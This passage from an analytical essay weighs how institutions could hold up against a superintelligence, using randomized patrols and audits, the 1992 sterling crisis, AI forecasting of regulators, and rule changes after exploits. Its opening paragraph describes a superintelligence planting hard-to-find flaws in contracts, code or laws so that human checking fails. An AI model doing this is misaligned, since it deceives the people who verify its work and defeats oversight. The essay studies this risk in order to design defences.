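This case weakens Barak and Edelman's later suggestion that people can check an AI system's work even when they couldn't have produced it. Checking is easy if the system wants to prove that its work is sound, but it can be infeasible if the system has designed the work to hide a flaw. Because hiding a flaw is much easier than finding one, a superintelligence could hide one in a contract, a computer program or a draft law even if it couldn't solve hard problems itself.

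Buyers can protect themselves by insisting that a public lottery assign loans to derivatives, which prevents the seller from planting bad loans, or by buying only simple products. Arora and colleagues also describe more complicated payment rules that make the trick far less profitable. A government could similarly require an AI system to prove that its software meets a specification, but the proof would rule out only the flaws that the specification covers.

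### Randomized patrols and audits

An institution can also reduce a superintelligence's advantage by making some of its choices at random. Suppose an airport has one patrol dog and two terminals. An attacker gains 4 by striking the larger terminal and 1 by striking the smaller one, but nothing if the dog is there. If the airport sends the dog to the larger terminal with probability 0.8, the attacker averages 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 there and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 at the smaller one, and greater intelligence cannot raise that average.

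If the airport instead uses a fixed schedule with the same proportions, with the dog at the larger terminal for four days and then at the smaller one for a day, an attacker who watches for two weeks can strike the larger terminal on the unguarded day and gain 4. The airport loses five times as much with the fixed schedule, even though the dog does the same amount of work.

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints and which terminals to patrol with dogs. James Pita, Milind Tambe and colleagues at the University of Southern California designed the program, which computes a commitment strategy that allows for several types of attacker with different aims. The Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard later adopted related systems.

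Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether such schedules work, but audits provide better evidence. In 2003 Brazil began choosing municipalities for anti-corruption audits by public lottery. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had been audited before with those that had not, and estimated in 2018 that an earlier audit reduced corruption by 8 percent.

Randomization has limits against a more capable opponent. It protects only the targets on the defender's list, and the right probabilities depend on estimates of what the attacker wants. The airport in the example also relies on stopping or punishing anyone it catches, since an attacker who could keep trying without penalty would find the larger terminal unguarded one day in five. Attacks on computer systems are often easy to repeat and hard to trace, so random checks deter them less. Institutions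 must also keep the random draw secure, which they can do with dice, sealed machines or public lotteries.

### The cost of following published rules

Institutions are in some ways easier to predict than the people in them. Courts give reasons and follow precedent, agencies publish their procedures, and central banks may announce their actions in advance. People need this predictability to plan their lives, but opponents can use it too.

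In 1992 the British government was committed to keeping the pound above about 2.78 German marks. Speculators could therefore borrow pounds and sell them, knowing that the Bank of England would have to buy. If the pound held its value, they would lose little. If it fell, they could repay their loans with cheaper pounds. On September 16 the Bank spent billions buying pounds and the government announced two interest rate rises, but it gave up that evening. George Soros's fund made about $1 billion. Because the government had announced its strategy, the speculators only had to judge that it could not sustain it, and they could do that without knowing what any minister was thinking.

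Companies now pay AI forecasters for similar insight into institutions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic supplies a large American firm with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. This counts against premise 3 of the objection, at least for the near future. A regulator that must publish a draft rule, invite comments and explain its decision reveals much of what it will do next.

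An institution can keep its rules fixed and randomize how it enforces them. Taxpayers, for example, can know the law without knowing whom the tax office will audit. But some decisions can't be randomized. A court can assign cases to judges by lottery, but it can't choose verdicts that way, because its job is to decide cases on their merits.

An institution can also leave its officials some discretion. Since 2013, British tax law has let the authorities cancel the benefits of an abusive scheme even if the scheme follows the letter of the other rules. Discretion makes it harder to plan around the law, for honest taxpayers as well as dishonest ones. It also gives officials more power to make exceptions, which makes persuading or bribing them more valuable.

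Finally, an institution can change a rule after someone has exploited it. Automated trading seems to have contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, regulators responded with new automatic halts to trading. Legislatures usually need months or years to make such changes. A system that could find a new loophole every week would stay ahead of them, unless they had given someone the power to suspend a transaction before working out the rule.
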